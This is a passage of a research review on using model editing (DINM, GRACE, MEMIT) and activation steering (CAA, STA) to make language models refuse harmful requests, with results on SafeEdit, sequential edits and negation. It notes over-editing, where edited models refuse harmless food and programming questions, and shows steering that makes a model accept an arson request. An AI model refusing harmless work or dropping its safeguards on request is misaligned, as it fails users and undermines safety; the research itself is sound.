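Most of the 2024 experiments restored the original model after every edit. In practice, a developer who discovers a new attack would want to edit the model already in use, and Wang and colleagues named this as a task for future work. Dong and colleagues tried it by using DINM to edit each model on ten unsafe requests, one after another, without resetting it. After each edit, they tested the model on all ten requests. If the edits were compatible, failures should have fallen steadily.

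That happened only on Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became increasingly repetitive. Ministral-8B kept writing normal text but gave more unsafe answers, which suggests that later edits undid earlier ones. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits. The test used ten requests in a single order, and another order might have gone better. Still, a method that fails after a handful of edits is a poor fit for a product that faces new attacks every week.

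In factual editing, small, targeted changes can do more damage than further training once they accumulate. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a sequence of 283 updates about cancer treatments and measured the loss in general ability. With MEMIT, the average loss was between 26 and 39 percent, depending on the kind of ability. With AlphaEdit, a newer editor designed to limit interference between edits, it was between 53 and 82 percent. Fine-tuning on the same updates reduced general ability by only about 3.5 to 5.6 percent. The study did not include DINM or any safety edits, and hundreds of factual corrections may harm a model differently from a few edits that teach it to refuse.

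Thede and colleagues also tested GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, somewhat as ToxEdit does. It reduced the models' general ability by less than 4 percent. However, its updates worked for the original question but had almost no effect when the researchers reworded it, so such an edit would be useless against an attacker who can rephrase.

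## Can editing deal with safety problems broader than a single fact?

GRACE's edits stopped working when someone reworded the question. DINM's edits generalized much further in the original tests, improving safety on kinds of harm unrelated to the example used for the edit. This is the best evidence that an edit can address a broad safety problem, though there are two possible explanations for it.

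### From one kind of harm to another

SafeEdit's nine categories range from insults and bias to crime, privacy and politics. Wang and colleagues edited a model with an example from one category, then tested it on all nine. They used only inputs that the original model had answered unsafely, so every safe answer was an improvement. On LLaMA2, between 73 and 83 percent of the answers in the other eight categories became safe, whichever category the example came from. On Mistral the range was 95 to 100 percent.

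The team's hypothesis that different harms trigger the same region is based on how often the layer search chose the same layer. But a layer is a coarse unit. Every request, harmful or not, passes through it, and two kinds of harm could depend on different weights among the 45 million that DINM edits there.

The other explanation is that the edit teaches the model to refuse. To produce the safe answers, the team told GPT-4 to begin with an apology for not fulfilling the request and then give a reason. An edit made with one such answer therefore teaches an opening that suits all nine categories. The loss probably encourages this. The term −log P(S | X) is a sum over the tokens of the safe answer,

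−log P(s₁ | X) − log P(s₂ | X, s₁) − …

and an apology is a very unlikely continuation of an attack prompt that ends with "Step 1, I will". The first few tokens should therefore contribute a lot to the sum. Once the model has apologized, the rest of a refusal follows more easily.

Two published replies from Mistral, edited with the stolen-art question, fit this account to different degrees. Asked about manipulating stocks, the model apologized and wrote that manipulating the stock market is illegal and unethical, adapting its refusal to the topic. Asked about using foul language to intimidate someone, it repeated several times that it was "illegal and unethical to assist with that", a reason that comes from the stolen-art answer and hardly fits the new question.

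The scores don't settle whether the edit changed a single region behind all harm or gave the model a habit of refusing. After an edit about privacy, LLaMA2 scored between 73.97 and 75.07 percent in each of the other eight categories, though privacy might seem to have more in common with crime than with pornography. Either explanation would produce such similar scores. But LLaMA2 scored about 98 percent in the category of the example used for the edit, over 20 points higher than in the others, and a model that refused everything would not show that gap.

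Two experiments could separate the explanations. The first would pair each harmful question with a harmless one that shares its topic, wording and attack prompt, such as a question about selling stolen art and one about selling inherited art. If the edit repaired something specific to harm, refusals should rise only on the harmful questions. The second would use DINM to teach a model to refuse a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, with the same kind of apology. If safety then improved as much as before across all nine categories, the harmful content of the original example would have contributed nothing. The over-editing found later, when edited models refused questions about food and programming, favors the refusal explanation, but those questions were not matched to harmful ones.

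### What the first paper left undone

Wang and her co-authors left sequential editing for future work, and Dong and colleagues later tried it. Wang's team also wanted to try batch editing, which makes many edits at once. They called their method of locating toxicity relatively simple and hoped to trace toxicity to individual neurons rather than a whole layer. They planned to extend the work to other languages and to models that handle images as well as text.

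Other researchers still hope to use editing on broader safety problems. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) presents editing as a quick repair between rounds of safety training, for risks that emerge faster than a developer can retrain. Its future directions include editing abstract safety concepts, such as a policy on age-restricted content. It also calls safety fine-tuning essential for systematic alignment, so editing would supplement SFT or DPO rather than replace them.

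*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* addresses two of the gaps. It starts from a sparse set of "safety neurons" and computes a weight change from a formula, with no training. The change maps the model's internal representations of harmful requests in languages with little training data onto those that already lead to refusals in well-covered languages. A constraint keeps the change out of directions that matter for general abilities. In tests on eight languages with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, attacks in the less-covered languages succeeded much less often, with little effect on reasoning. The edit targets something broader than a fact, but it needs a model that is already safe in some languages. It extends earlier safety training to other languages, whereas DINM was supposed to fix problems that such training leaves behind.

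### Edits that ignore the word "not"

A more basic doubt is whether editors change what a model represents or only what it tends to write. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine factual editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". The researchers then added "not" to the end of the prompt. A model that had absorbed the new fact should now give some other language.

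They also reversed the edit, using the statement that her mother tongue is not English, and tested the model with and without the negation. These are the percentages of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target answer ("English" in the example) after editing with MEMIT:

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
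|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The second and fourth columns should be close to zero. The fourth is the most damaging result, because an edit that denied a claim usually led the model to assert it. The second is harder to interpret, since a model might handle "is not" badly even without an edit. It would help to know how often the unedited model completes the negated sentence with "French".

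Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse on all four datasets, but Wiki-Counterfact is an exception for the second column. On that dataset, with all nine editors, the edited models gave the target answer to negated questions at most about 8 percent of the time for Llama 3 and 15 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary edits also succeeded less often on this dataset, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between forceful editing and real understanding. They may be right, but a drop from 77.5 to 6.2 percent also suggests that some edited models do take negation into account. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, so the results describe heavily edited models rather than the effect of a single careful change.

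In a second test, the edited model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. On Multi-Counterfact, Qwen gave the target answer 93.4 percent of the time after editing with MEMIT but judged the matching statement correctly only 37.3 percent of the time. It often completed a sentence with "English" and then failed to confirm that the completed sentence was true.

Liu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing editing with adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a tiny, meaningless change to an input to force a chosen output. Editing methods also search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and may likewise find a shortcut, which here would be a link between "Darrieux" and "English" that bypasses the rest of the sentence.

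Such a link is likely because of how these editors work. Like ROME, they take their key from the last token of the subject. The model processes text from left to right, so it processes "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not". The key is therefore identical in both sentences, and the edit adds the same push toward "English". Only the processing of later words could cancel that push, and the editing method does nothing to encourage this.

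Liu and colleagues did not test DINM, and this mechanism doesn't apply to it. DINM has no subject token, and it adjusts the weights on the tokens of the answer, after the model has read the whole request. The more general criticism does apply, because DINM's formula rewards refusal and uses only one harmless question to counterbalance that. For safety, the equivalent of adding "not" would be the question about how banks protect their cash machines, which a shortcut based on single words would block.

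### From weights to activations

Wang's next paper on safety kept the SafeEdit benchmark but left the model's weights alone. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used steering to change its activations instead. In the standard method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the developer records a hidden state for a safe answer and one for an unsafe answer, then subtracts:

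v = h_safe − h_unsafe.

During later use, the model adds a multiple of this vector to its hidden state, h + λv, where λ sets the strength. But v also contains whatever else distinguishes the two answers, such as tone or length, and DINM's layer search has the same weakness.

The team's method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), tries to filter out the unwanted parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally each number corresponds to one recognizable feature, which the team calls an atom. STA has four steps:

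1. Run the model on many questions with safe and unsafe answers, and convert the hidden states into atoms.
2. For each atom, calculate how much more strongly it is active on safe answers, and how much more often.
3. Keep the atoms that pass a threshold on both measures and set the rest to zero.
4. Convert the remaining atoms back into an ordinary vector and use it for steering.

The table compares both methods with the unsteered models on SafeEdit and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All figures are percentages.

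| Model | SafeEdit: unsteered | CAA | STA | GSM8K: unsteered | CAA | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 62.30 | 85.78 | 89.93 | 67.55 | 68.54 | 65.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 70.37 | 91.48 | 95.78 | 75.66 | 75.21 | 71.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.78 | 68.67 | 70.81 | 43.97 | 44.35 | 39.35 |

STA was the safest on every model, but CAA achieved nearly as much, so most of the gain over the unsteered model came from steering itself. STA is meant to reduce side effects by acting more precisely, yet it lowered arithmetic scores more than CAA did on all three models, even though the team had scaled the two vectors to the same length. Losses on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were under two points. Steering also did more damage to general abilities at the layers where it improved safety most.

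Steering did address one problem with DINM, its dependence on a safety sentence added to every query. Wang and colleagues converted written safety instructions into steering vectors and found that the model resisted attacks better with the vectors than with the same instructions in words. Attack prompts may work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful question, and steering increased its attention to that question. But someone running a private copy of the model can remove a steering vector, just as they can remove a safety sentence.

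The group has presented this impermanence as an advantage. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast *EasyEdit2* with the original EasyEdit, which permanently altered the model. The new toolkit lets a user remove an intervention, adjust its strength or combine it with others without changing the underlying weights. They warn that increasing the strength does not always improve the result and can make the model unstable. They also show that the same control can make a model safer or less safe. In their safety example, the original model refuses a request for a guide to arson, while the steered model enthusiastically accepts. They chose this example because most current models are already safe, so a demonstration had to make one unsafe.

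Wang's move to steering looks like a widening of approach rather than a rejection of weight editing. In a paper she co-wrote, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both into a single formula. A layer that normally turns its input h into Wh + b instead produces

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb).

A weight edit supplies ΔW, while steering supplies only Δb, and the multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength. This difference matters for safety because a weight edit's contribution, ΔW·h, depends on the input. It could in principle be large for harmful requests and small for harmless ones, whereas basic steering adds the same vector to both.

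To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues separated two effects of an intervention. Preference is how strongly the model leans toward a desired quality, and utility is whether it still does the task. If the task is to review a restaurant and the desired quality is a positive tone, a glowing review scores high on both. A string of cheerful nonsense has the right tone but no utility. They measured both effects using a matched pair of answers, one with the quality and one without, whose probabilities are P₊ and P₋:

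preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)].

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and covered traits such as psychopathy and power-seeking. Weight edits, steering vectors and LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning with small added matrices, all behaved similarly. As the strength increased, preference rose steadily and then leveled off. Utility was highest with almost no intervention and declined as the strength grew in either direction. The weight edits changed only the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, which is also the part DINM edits, so the trade-off probably affects DINM as well. That would fit Dong and colleagues' finding that raising DINM's learning rate produced safer but more repetitive text.

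The proposed explanation is that a model's hidden states normally stay within a limited region that its later layers have learned to handle, and a strong intervention pushes them out of it. Curves based on this idea fit the measurements with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But the explanation is less well supported than the trade-off itself, because the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters, enough to fit many smooth curves equally well. The measure of utility is also narrow, since a model that switched to a third, equally good review would appear to have become less useful.

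Xu and colleagues say that the application to safety-critical content remains largely unexplored. Their remedy for the trade-off, a training objective called SPLIT, shows why this application may be difficult. To preserve utility, SPLIT makes both answers in a pair more likely while keeping the preferred one ahead by a margin. This is harmless when the pair is a good and a bad restaurant review. In detoxification, the second answer would be the guide to hacking an ATM, so the developer would be training the intervention to make that guide more likely too.
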